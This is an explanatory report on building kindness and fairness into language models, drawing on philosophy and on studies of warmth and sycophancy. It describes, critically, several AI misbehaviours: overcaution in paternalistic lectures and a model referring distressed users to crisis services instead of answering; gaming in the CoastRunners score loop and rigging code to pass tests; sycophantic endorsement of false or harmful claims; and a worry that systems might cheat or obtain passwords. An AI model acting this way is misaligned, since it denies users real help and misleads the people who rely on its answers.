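# Grounding AI Development in Kindness and Fairness: What It Demands of Developers and Leaders

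## What the demand is and on whom it falls

Many people hold that companies should build artificial intelligence on human values, including kindness and fairness. They mostly have in mind language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions, write text and computer code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks. Researchers call the effort to make such systems behave in line with human values "value alignment". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into the technical problem of getting a system to reliably do what it ought to do and the normative problem of deciding what that is.

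In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, a 2024 interview with the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, argued that AI is a tool and has no values except human ones. She concluded that the people who develop and govern AI are responsible for it, and that it should improve the human condition for individuals, communities and society as a whole. If she is right, every AI product carries human values, whether or not the company that made it chose them deliberately.

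Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who advises the British government, told Xinhua, China's state news agency, in October 2026 that technical safeguards and regulation may not be enough, and that he wants developers to encode values in the systems themselves (Shao, 2026, *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*). He would look for values that different societies share and avoid imposing one ethical tradition on everyone. He also worries that a capable system may cheat or obtain passwords in ways its developers never foresaw. Li's view of AI as a tool explains where a system's values come from, but unlike a hammer, an AI system may not act on the values its makers chose.

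The demand has reached company leaders, at least on paper. In September 2026 King Charles III brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the follow-up talks, published ten principles (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). Participants came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles call for AI that is safe, honest and transparent by design, and for a fair sharing of its benefits and burdens. The foundation offers them as values and limits against which people can judge their choices, not as a system of regulation.

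Hardly anyone objects to a general call for kindness and fairness, but a company can endorse one and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. The demand has content only if it changes some decision. Suppose a company tries two versions of a chatbot. People spend longer with the first because it agrees with them, while the second tells them more often that they are mistaken. If the company is committed to kindness, that should affect which version it releases, even when the first would earn more.

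### How companies make a language model, and where values enter

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers gather an enormous body of writing, including web pages, books and computer code. A training program repeatedly hides the next fragment of text, has the model predict it, and adjusts the numbers to improve the prediction. Values enter through the developers' choice of text. They decide which languages to include, which websites to drop, and whether to remove abuse or keep it so that the model can recognise it. After pre-training, the model can continue a cruel message about as readily as a considerate one.

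Post-training is the further training that shapes how the model behaves towards users. Developers show it sample answers to imitate. They then have people or another AI model pick the better answer from each of many pairs, and they convert these judgments into a numerical score, the reward. Further training adjusts the model so that its answers score a higher reward. For some tasks a program can supply the reward directly, for instance by checking whether code runs. Values enter post-training through the judgments and the guidance given to the judges. If the judges favour flattering answers, the model will learn to flatter. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) points out that research of this kind rarely defines what a value is, and that many researchers fall back on ready-made values attached to existing datasets and tests.

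Gabriel argues that developers still face moral choices when they build a system that learns from human examples. Somebody has to decide whose conduct counts as a good example, which data to learn from, and whether to leave out people whose behaviour is plainly unethical.

Companies also write specifications, which describe how they want a model to behave. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes Claude's constitution. Developers can use a specification to produce training examples and grade answers, and outsiders can compare it with what the model does.

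The finished model then usually passes to other businesses. A bank or tutoring company that deploys it writes standing instructions, which the model receives before anything the customer types and which the customer normally never sees. These can narrow the subjects it will discuss, set its tone, or tell it to recommend the company's own products. Product design also determines whether the chatbot remembers past conversations, whether it sends reminders to come back, and what happens when a user seems to be a child. The last stage is release, when the company decides who gets the model, after which tests, and what would make it withdraw the model.

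### Which choices fall to developers and which to leaders

In this report, a "developer" is a person or team that designs, trains, tests or maintains an AI system. A "leader" is someone with authority over the company's goals, budget, staff or releases, such as an executive or board member. Companies divide these roles differently, and in a small firm one person may hold both, but the typical division is roughly as follows.

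| Stage | Developers typically choose | Leaders typically choose |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Which sources to keep, filter or repeat | Which data to pay for; which languages and markets justify the cost |
| Post-training | Sample answers, guidance for judges, what earns reward | How much time, money and staff the work gets |
| Specification | Wording, worked cases, repair of contradictions | Which value gives way when two conflict; final approval |
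| Deployers' instructions | Which behaviours an instruction can switch off | Which customers to accept, and on what terms |
| Product design | Defaults and details of each feature | The measure by which a feature counts as a success |
| Release | Which tests to run and how to report them | Whether the results are good enough; delay or withdrawal |

Leaders carry more of the moral responsibility than talk of "building values in" suggests. The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) treats alignment as organisational as well as technical work, using fairness as an example. Developers have methods for detecting and reducing bias, but someone must first choose the notion of fairness that suits the decision at hand, and then decide how much remaining bias is acceptable. Measurement alone can't determine that limit. A developer can report how many more mistakes a system makes about one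 group than another, but people with the authority to refuse must decide whether to sell it in that state.

Leaders also choose the goals that developers work towards, and those goals can leave out what users value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) gives the example of recommendation systems, which select what people see on social media. A user wants meaningful connection with other people, but the system measures engagement, the company measures daily active users, and the market measures quarterly revenue. Everyone involved may do their job well, and the user may still end up scrolling compulsively. A developer told to raise engagement can do little for connection by writing a kinder specification, because the measure of success doesn't include connection.

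Developers are also responsible, because they often choose the stand-in measure themselves, they see the test results first, and they know which results a summary for executives would hide. When asked what engineers owe, Li listed the law, professional norms and a person's own ethical values. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, responded to the Dumfries House principles by asking for clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. A table like the one above starts to provide that clarity by showing who makes each choice, but it doesn't settle how much blame leaders bear for a bad one.

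### Values, and what people confuse with them

People often use "human values" loosely to mean several things that a system might follow. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the research, found that writers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. Gabriel, however, distinguishes between them.

At midnight a woman asks a chatbot to write an email resigning from her job and blaming a colleague for it. Her *instruction* is to write the email. Her *intention* may be to get away from a manager who humiliated her that afternoon. Her *preference*, judging by her past use of the chatbot, is for replies that take her side. Her *interest*, meaning what is good for her, may be to sleep on it and find another job first. *Values* concern what the system ought to do, all things considered. It should respect that the decision is hers, be honest about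 the risk, and avoid helping to blame a colleague for something he did not do.

Each of the narrower targets fails somewhere. Literal obedience to instructions fails as it did for King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Gabriel gives a real case in which developers trained a program to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following people's intentions works better, but people can intend harm or be misinformed.

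Preferences are practical to use because a company can observe them, at least as they show in behaviour. Gabriel objects that people prefer things that hurt them, as in addiction; that some preferences are about controlling or harming others; and that people who have had little learn to want little. The last objection is a concern for fairness, since a system that gives people what they have learned to expect will continue past discrimination. Edelman and colleagues add that a record of choices does not include the reasons for them. The data look the same whether someone puts career before family out of ambition or because of social pressure.

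Interests come closer to a suitable target for alignment, and Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the elements of well-being, such as health, shelter and relationships, than about most moral questions. But stealing may be in someone's interest, and that does not entitle them to steal. A system aligned with values can take account of other people's claims. It can also combine the other targets by giving weight to what a user asks for, within limits that protect everyone else. However, someone has to choose the values. Philosophers dispute whether moral claims are true independently of what people believe, but Gabriel observes that in practice a company can only align a system with beliefs about value.

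### Why no list of acts defines kindness

Choosing values as the target does not settle what each one requires. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values do not define one fixed target, and that even after someone has chosen a target, turning it into an objective a system can use remains difficult. Moral philosophers have studied a particular version of this difficulty, which arises with words such as "kind", for decades.

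The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the standard term to Bernard Williams, who in 1985 distinguished "thick" concepts from "thin" ones. "Good" and "right" are thin because they express approval of an act but barely describe it. "Kind", "cruel" and "selfish" are thick because they both evaluate and describe. A selfish act, for example, is bad in some way and must involve putting oneself ahead of others. Similarly, someone who calls a decision fair approves of it and makes a claim about how it treats people relative to one another.

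If the philosopher John McDowell was right, a developer cannot teach a model kindness by writing down its descriptive half as a list of acts and training the model on the list. If a neutral description matched "kind" exactly, a person who had learned only the description, with no grasp of why anyone admires kindness, could sort new acts into kind and unkind as the rest of us do. McDowell thought this impossible, because such a person would not know how to judge cases that nobody had considered when writing the description. Telling a friend that her novel does not work can be kind a month before she sends it to publishers and cruel on the evening of her father's funeral. The act is the same, and it is hard to state the difference without using the idea of kindness again.

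Other philosophers hold that description and evaluation are separate parts. Stephan Burton, for example, analyses "selfish" as roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The dispute is unsettled, but Burton's version gives little help to someone writing a list, since which instances count still depends on the circumstances. There may also be a neutral pattern that fits every case, even if nobody can put it into words. A model that learns from many examples might conceivably pick up such a pattern where a rule-writer could not. It would then rely on whoever supplied the examples, and societies can understand a word like "courage" so differently that they have different concepts of it.

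### From a value to something a developer can check

Developers still need requirements that they can build to and test. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed the values hierarchy as a tool for deriving such requirements from values. The hierarchy, set out in *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024), has a general value at the top, norms beneath it that express what respecting the value means in a given setting, and design requirements at the bottom that are specific enough to check. In a health app, for example, the value of privacy might lead to the norm that users control who sees their medical data, and that norm to the requirement that the app have a screen where they can grant and withdraw each permission.

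How designers understand privacy changes the app they build. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as it can and delete it after a while. If it means that information should flow only where people find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers must establish those expectations beforehand and build them in. Designers therefore decide what a value means before they set the requirements, and they can easily do so without noticing. Van de Poel suggests also reading the hierarchy upwards, by asking what each requirement is for. If nobody can say, the requirement may be a habit, or it may serve a value that nobody has admitted to.

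Writing the steps down also helps people outside the design team. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), an account of a lecture by Van de Poel, notes that explicit choices allow the people affected to hold designers to account. They can also find out whether they disagree about the value itself, what it means, or only a number in the design requirements.

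One of the lecture's examples was housing for hens. The value was animal welfare, a norm was enough living space, and a requirement was at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, less than a sheet of A4 paper. Someone in the audience asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said his approach does not cover it, because the approach starts after someone has decided what to design. In an AI company, leaders usually make that decision.

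## What kindness requires of a model, and how to test for it

Before deriving requirements from kindness, a developer has to define it. In the *Rhetoric*, a guide to public speaking from the fourth century BC, Aristotle defined kindness as help given to someone in need for that person's sake, not in return for anything or for the helper's own advantage. He thought it greater if the need is great, the help is hard to get, or nobody else offers it. He considered someone who stands by us in poverty or exile kind even if they can do little, and cited a man who gave somebody a mat. The Greek word, *kharis*, can also mean gratitude, and the chapter may be about that instead, but the definition is useful either way.

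The political theorist Joan Tronto approached the subject through care, the everyday work of looking after people. She divided good care into four elements. *Attentiveness* is noticing that someone has a need, *responsibility* is taking on the task of meeting it, and *competence* is meeting it well. *Responsiveness* is paying attention to how the person receives the help, because they may see their need differently from the helper. Her work belongs to care ethics, a school of moral philosophy that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, took shape in the mid-1980s and stresses motivation, emotion and the particulars of each case.

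Competence is easy to overlook. Randall (2018), in *Values in Good Caring Relations*, points out that the philosopher Virginia Held left it out of her list of seven values of care, which includes empathy, sensitivity and trustworthiness. A developer who overlooks competence may build a chatbot that comforts a frightened parent and then tells them the wrong dose of a medicine, which on Tronto's account is a failure of care even if the wording is gentle.

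### Motive and conduct

Aristotle's definition of kindness depends on why the helper helped. He advised speakers who want to deny that an act was kind to argue that the helper was serving his own interest, acted by accident or under compulsion, or was only returning a favour. These arguments would be easy to make against a chatbot, because a company sells it for profit and training has shaped its answers. Nobody knows whether a language model has motives in Aristotle's sense. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude’s Constitution* that Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has some kind of consciousness.

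One could therefore reserve the word "kind" for people. A ramp at a library door isn't kind, though whoever had it built may have been, and any kindness in a chatbot would likewise belong to the company that made it. Motive then becomes easier to investigate, since one can find out whether a company added a feature to meet users' needs or to keep them subscribed. One could also say that users need a chatbot to act as a kind person would, whether or not it has a kind person's inner life. A developer can accept both positions.

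Aristotle judged motives by conduct. He suggested that a helper was not acting for a man's sake if he had refused the same man a smaller service, did as much for the man's enemies, or knew that what he gave was worthless. A developer can make similar comparisons by checking whether a model gives worse help to a rude user, or praises a business plan when the user wrote it but criticizes the same plan when a stranger did. A kind person's help depends on what someone needs, so a model whose help depends on the user's approval instead fails the test of conduct, whatever is going on inside it.

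A model's motives, or whatever plays their part, still matter in practice because they affect what it does in situations nobody tested. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest. They worry that it would also learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person in front of it. This is a conjecture about how models generalise, but it gives developers a reason to specify the purpose of each requirement as well as the conduct it calls for.

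### Niceness, obedience and paternalism

Niceness is a pleasant manner that can accompany kindness or replace it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with an example in which a user says he likes a poem and asks whether the model likes it too, when the model would otherwise judge it to be poor. The model could say that it sees why he likes the poem but thinks it has important flaws, or that it sees why he likes it and finds it excellent. Both answers are nice, but the second is sycophantic because it tells him what he wants to hear at the expense of the truth. The paper calls the quality of the first answer "receptive independence", meaning that the model engages with the person's view and keeps its own judgment. A reply can also be kind without being nice, as when a user describes the symptoms of a stroke and the model tells them to call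 an ambulance now.

Obedience can also fall short of kindness, as with the woman who wanted a resignation email at midnight. If a programmer asks a model to make failing code pass its tests and the model can't find a real fix, Askell and Carlsmith want it to say so rather than rig the code to pass. But they don't want it to treat every instruction as suspect. If the programmer wants a bug fixed in a way the model thinks unwise, the model can voice its concern and should then try to do it the programmer's way.

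A developer who tries too hard to keep a model from being obedient ends up making it paternalistic, so that it overrides or steers people's choices for their own good. The constitution lists everyday forms of paternalism, such as unrequested lectures, needless warnings, condescension about what people can handle, and watered-down answers presented as the model's best. If someone wants to do something legal but very dangerous, the model may express concern, but the decision remains theirs.

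Withholding information is harder to judge. A patient with a serious diagnosis may want to talk about it without hearing how likely the treatment is to work. A model is being paternalistic if it withholds the odds on the assumption that she couldn't bear them, rather than gently finding out what she wants to know.

Dependence raises the same difficulty. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while also caring whether they have other people to turn to. This standard is sensible, but developers cannot observe what a user would endorse on reflection, so they have to ask users later or guess. Kindness to a user can also be unfair to someone outside the conversation, and developers have to specify which takes priority.

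### From kindness to requirements

One case in the constitution is small enough to trace through every level of a values hierarchy. Someone's pet has died of a preventable illness that wasn't caught in time, and they ask whether they could have done something differently. Askell and Carlsmith rule out white lies, even ones most people consider harmless, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. But they distinguish a strong duty not to deceive from a weak duty to volunteer information, which leaves room for tact. They suggest that Claude might point out that hindsight makes clear what wasn't clear at the time, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared.

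The case needs more detail to produce requirements that someone can check. Suppose a woman's cat stopped eating, she waited four days before calling a vet, and the cat died of an infection that antibiotics would probably have cured on the first day. With kindness at the top, the lower levels of the hierarchy might look like this.

| Norm | Requirement in this case | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
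| Leave no false belief | The reply neither states nor implies that nothing could have saved the cat | Show the reply to people who don't know the facts and ask whether earlier treatment would have helped |
| Choose the emphasis for her sake | It gives at least one true reason not to judge herself by what she knows now | Find the sentence and compare it with the facts she gave |
| Attend to what she needs | It doesn't list the signs she missed, unless she asks or has another animal at risk | Run the case with and without a second cat |
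| Be competent | Whatever it says about the illness is correct | Have a vet read it |
| Leave the judgment to her | It doesn't tell her how to feel | Look for instructions about her feelings |
| Respond to how she takes it | If she asks again, it gives a plain answer and stays gentle | Send a second message that repeats the question |

A reply could meet these requirements in two sentences: "Earlier treatment would probably have saved her. But on the first day, all you knew was that she had skipped a meal, and cats do that for many harmless reasons."

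Reading the hierarchy upwards, as Van de Poel recommends, also helps developers identify requirements to drop. Opening with an expression of sympathy would show attentiveness here. But if every reply had to open that way, the model would also express sympathy to people who ask about train times, where doing so affects only the tone and serves no norm in the table.

### Where the requirements clash

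The constitution forbids Claude to create false impressions through "selective emphasis", yet its advice in the pet case is to choose what to emphasise. The two are consistent only if the chosen emphasis creates no false belief, which depends on the rest of the reply. Both suggested consolations may be true, but if the woman asks whether she could have done something differently and hears nothing else, she may well conclude that she couldn't. The constitution's wording is also oddly loose, saying that Claude "shouldn't necessarily" state that nothing could have been done. A developer would do better to adopt the stricter rule in the table's first row.

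The consolation may be untrue. Suppose the woman had rung the vet on the first day, been told to bring the cat in, and decided to wait. She would then have had the clarity that, according to the reply, she lacked. The model can learn this only from her, which is a reason to ask. But answering a painful question with another question can seem evasive, and the constitution counts deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as a breach of honesty. A workable compromise is to answer first, keep the consolation to what her account supports, and ask afterwards.

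She may also need the details the model would spare her. If she has a second cat that has stopped eating, listing the signs she missed becomes the kindest thing the model can do. Her need has turned a weak duty to share information into a strong one. Requirements for kindness therefore have to include conditions, and a test that uses only one version of each case won't cover them.

The hardest clash is between comfort and truth, because the woman might prefer the lie. Askell and Carlsmith define deception as trying to create false beliefs that someone hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. A grieving owner might consent, so this definition may not rule out lying to her. They defend the ban on white lies partly because Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. The ban also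 helps grieving owners. If people know that a chatbot tells every owner they could have done nothing, an owner for whom this is true has no reason to believe it. This is a reply to the objection that the ban denies one grieving woman comfort for the benefit of strangers.

### Why a warmer tone is a poor substitute

Since kindness takes this much work to specify, developers may be tempted to train for a warm manner and hope that the rest follows. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this approach in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies by ChatGPT, taken from 1,617 real conversations, to sound warmer without changing their content. They then gave five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o itself, a small amount of further training (fine-tuning) on the rewritten replies. Each model answered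 questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories before and after the fine-tuning.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 10 to 30 points, but that is not the average. Errors rose by 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when a user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when a user stated a mistaken belief. In one example, a user who is feeling down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm model says it is sorry he feels down and agrees that the Earth is flat.

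To test whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 6.99 points. On standard tests of broad knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, the warm models performed about as well as the originals, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the harm.

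Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, replied that much of the damage may come from the conversations used for training. They rebuilt the dataset at almost ten times the size and trained three small models on it, once with warm replies and once with the original ones. The original replies did about as much damage, and sometimes more. A Llama model lost 9 points on a test of truthfulness with either set of replies. A DeepSeek model lost 14 points on general knowledge with the original replies and 5 with the warm ones. Their explanation is that casual chats with many turns prepare a model poorly for single factual questions.

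Both findings may be right. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, and in the earlier study the smallest model was also the one that lost general ability. The cold-trained models were all larger. However, GPT-4o had rewritten the cold replies and, as a better writer, may have improved them, so they don't isolate the effect of the conversations. Training a large model on the unaltered replies would help settle the matter.

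Shi and colleagues' own results are also evidence against warmth in every reply. In a second experiment, they used 4,803 training examples that matched the tests, and most of the damage disappeared. But the models trained to be warm everywhere still did worse on a test of honesty under pressure, by 23 points for Llama, 13 for DeepSeek and 9 for Qwen. Other models were trained to be warm when giving emotional support, direct about mathematics, firm about false claims and professional about medicine. All three of these selectively warm models scored higher on that test than their uniformly warm counterparts. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance, and the selectively warm models generally sounded less empathetic. Even so, a developer who wants a warm model has good reason to specify when it should be warm.

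### Why taking the user's side is a poor substitute

A model can also seem kind by telling people that they did nothing wrong. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 models do this. They chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51% of cases. The researchers also collected 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47%. Models have changed since, so current rates may differ.

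Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people on the effects of such endorsement. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Participants whose chatbot took their side came away 25% more convinced that they were right, and 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of this group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group.

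As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite, because the critical chatbot disapproved of what people had done and there was no neutral one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, later compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation, the flattering version had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Neither outcome measures willingness to apologise, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests the size of the effect depends on the comparison.

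In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. The endorsement affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but tone made no significant difference to either. This is encouraging for developers because it implies that a model could stay friendly without doing this particular harm.

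However, some tests for sycophancy would give such a model a worse score. Isley and colleagues examined measures of "social sycophancy" that count validation, indirectness and positivity as warning signs. They had a model rewrite human replies from the same Reddit forum to be more considerate while still telling the poster they were in the wrong. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the measures scored the rewritten replies as more sycophantic. In paired comparisons, 200 people rated the considerate versions of the human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, while the rewritten model replies gained only 0.13 points.

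Training a model to score well on those measures might make it curt without making it more honest. The criticism doesn't apply to Cheng and colleagues' main measure, which counts only whether a reply explicitly endorses what the person did. Isley and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Just telling a model to be receptive can make it defer more, but settling its judgment before asking for a receptive reply made it more considerate without making it more deferential.

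### Ratings at the time and wellbeing later

Tronto tells a story in *Creating Caring Institutions* (2019) about a teacher who said she could tell which schools had caring staff just by being in the building. Tronto believed her, but wanted criteria that people without this ability could use. AI companies need such criteria too, and the most readily available are users' ratings and whether users come back.

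User ratings are a poor test of kindness because they favor flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. They often called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". A company that uses such ratings to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the more flattering one. This problem became public when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

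The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues gives the clearest comparison of how people feel right after using a chatbot with how they fare later. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day. After each session, users of the flattering version reported feeling more understood and in a better mood than users of the other two. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their social lives away from the chatbot than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, but seem to have enjoyed it less.

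That difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure in the study's plan. Three weeks is also a short time. But the session ratings would not have revealed the problem, and letting users choose would not have either. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three styles and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

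Trials of this kind are slow, so developers need earlier signs. The fall in social satisfaction was accompanied by a smaller gap between how understood people felt by others and how understood they felt by the chatbot. The gap was 0.56 points with the neutral version and 0.13 with the flattering one. A company could ask users how understood they feel by each after a few days. The statistics don't prove that the narrower gap caused the fall in satisfaction, so the company would have to confirm the link in a longer trial before relying on it.

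Observing existing users is easier than running a trial but gives weaker evidence about causes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who use chatbots for company, and reports that those who used them more heavily, or confided in them more, went on using them and had lower wellbeing later. Heavy use at the start did not predict lower wellbeing directly, only through continued use. Chatbots may crowd out other people, or people whose lives are getting worse may keep turning to chatbots. Only random assignment can distinguish these explanations.

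Randomized trials can also show benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, across several institutions. People assigned to the app gained resilience and a stronger sense of belonging, while the control group stayed roughly level. The analysis included everyone assigned to the app, even those who barely opened it. A company that counts only the people who keep using its app will overstate the benefit, because those are the people who enjoy it. Results from a purpose-built app tell us little about a general chatbot, but a company could test its chatbot in the same way.

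### Graders, long conversations and benchmarks

Wellbeing trials can compare a few finished models, but during development someone has to grade thousands of replies, and graders disagree about kindness. Shi and colleagues asked three to five people to rate the empathy of each reply on a scale of 1 to 5. The raters used the scale very differently, but they tended to agree on which of several replies to the same question was most empathetic. Developers should therefore ask graders to compare replies rather than score them one at a time.

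Where the requirement is competence, the graders need expertise, as the vet does in the cat case. A developer also has to check that the experts agree more often than they would by chance. Suppose that two clinicians each pass 80 out of 100 replies and give the same verdict on 86. Two people who each passed 80% at random would agree on 68 on average (64 that both pass and 4 that both fail). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance (86 − 68 = 18) by the maximum possible (100 − 68 = 32), which gives 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A middling figure like this often means that the requirement is vague, and the developer should look at the replies on which the clinicians disagreed and rewrite the requirement. Sometimes the experts hold different views of what is kind, and then rewording it won't help.

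Companies increasingly use AI models as graders because they are cheap. Shi and colleagues checked several models against human comparisons of empathy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people in about 80% of cases and GPT-4o in 78%, though both were less reliable when the difference was subtle. A widely used automatic measure of warmth agreed in only 31% of cases, so it does not capture what people mean by empathy.

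Most of the evidence comes from short exchanges. The warmth study by Ibrahim and colleagues used single questions, and the three-week trial wiped the chatbot's memory after every conversation. Much less is known about what happens when someone talks to the same chatbot for hours, or when it remembers what they have confided over months. Isley and colleagues cite several studies in which models changed their position after users objected repeatedly, which is reason to worry about longer conversations. A developer could extend the cat case into a script in which the woman returns to her question ten or twenty times, each time pressing harder to hear that it wasn't her fault. The graders would then check that the facts in the last answer match those in the first, though the tone may change as she does.

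Ready-made benchmarks test only some of what kindness requires. Researchers use one of them, CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions, to score empathy. In Shi and colleagues' first experiment, training on warm replies raised the DeepSeek model's CounselBench score by about a quarter, while its accuracy on a test of medical knowledge fell by 9 points. Training on the original replies lowered medical accuracy by about as much, so warmth may not have been the cause, but a developer who looked only at CounselBench would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop in accuracy. Shi and colleagues also criticize the benchmark's narrow range of questions and their own reliance on an AI judge to grade the answers.

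They also built EmoFact, a test that measures care and competence together. It takes ordinary test questions and adds a sentence in which the user is sad, angry, happy or desperate. Honesty under pressure improved in all six versions of the models they tried, but accuracy in medical reasoning fell in five. The largest fall was in an unmodified Llama model, from 43% to 29%. It sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services instead of answering their medical questions. EmoFact is limited because its developers wrote the emotional sentences by hand and attached them to exam-style questions. It can show that a user's distress makes a model less accurate, but not whether the answer helped the user.

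## Which kind of fairness to build for, and how to measure it

A grader can often judge kindness from a single reply but usually needs at least two to judge fairness, because most complaints of unfairness compare how a system treated one person with how it treated another. A bank's letter refusing a loan reads the same whether the bank refuses everyone with that income or only women with that income. Some complaints need no comparison, as when a bank refuses someone because of a stranger's debts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that some scholars would call this unjust rather than unfair. Developers have to prevent both unjust and unfair treatment, but unfairness causes most of the difficulty because people disagree about what to compare.

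### Five ideas of fairness

Suppose a city housing office has 40 flats to let and 200 households apply. The office uses an AI system to score the applications and a chatbot to answer questions. At least five ideas of fairness are relevant to this work.

One kind of fairness is *treating like cases alike*. Two households with the same income, size and need should get the same score. This suits any decision that applies one rule many times, and a developer can test it by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the score changes. It doesn't settle which details make two cases alike. Sometimes fairness means ignoring a real difference. For example, airports scan everyone's bags although some travellers pose more risk than others, and most people think this is fair.

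To divide something scarce fairly, we need to know what each person is owed. The philosopher John Broome's answer is based on *claims*. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that a claim is a reason for giving someone a good that is owed to that person, such as a sick person's claim to see a doctor. Merely benefiting from something doesn't create a claim to it. For example, a cook who needs an onion has no claim on most people who own one. Claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength, so people with equal claims should be treated equally. But we have to decide what people have a claim to before we can measure how strong their claims are. If patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, a young patient has a stronger claim to a scarce treatment than an old one. If they only have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference.

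A flat can't be divided in proportion to claims the way money can. If two households have equal claims to the last flat, Broome's theory implies that leaving it empty would be perfectly fair, though wasteful, and he accepts that other reasons can outweigh fairness. A lottery is the next fairest option because it gives both households the same chance. For unequal claims he proposes a weighted lottery, in which a household with twice the claim has twice the chance. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016) defends this proposal against critics who think nobody could work out the weights.

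Broome's theory poses a problem for any system that ranks people. If the office gives flats to the 40 highest scorers, the household in 41st place has no chance, even if its claim is barely weaker than the 40th household's. The office might do better to admit that its scores can't separate the 30th household from the 60th, and draw lots among the households in that range.

*Fair procedure* concerns how the office reaches its decisions. Applicants should know the rules, be able to correct errors in their file, and be able to appeal to someone who can change the outcome. This matters most where nobody can check the result against a right answer. But even a faultless procedure can exclude people without internet access if they never hear about it.

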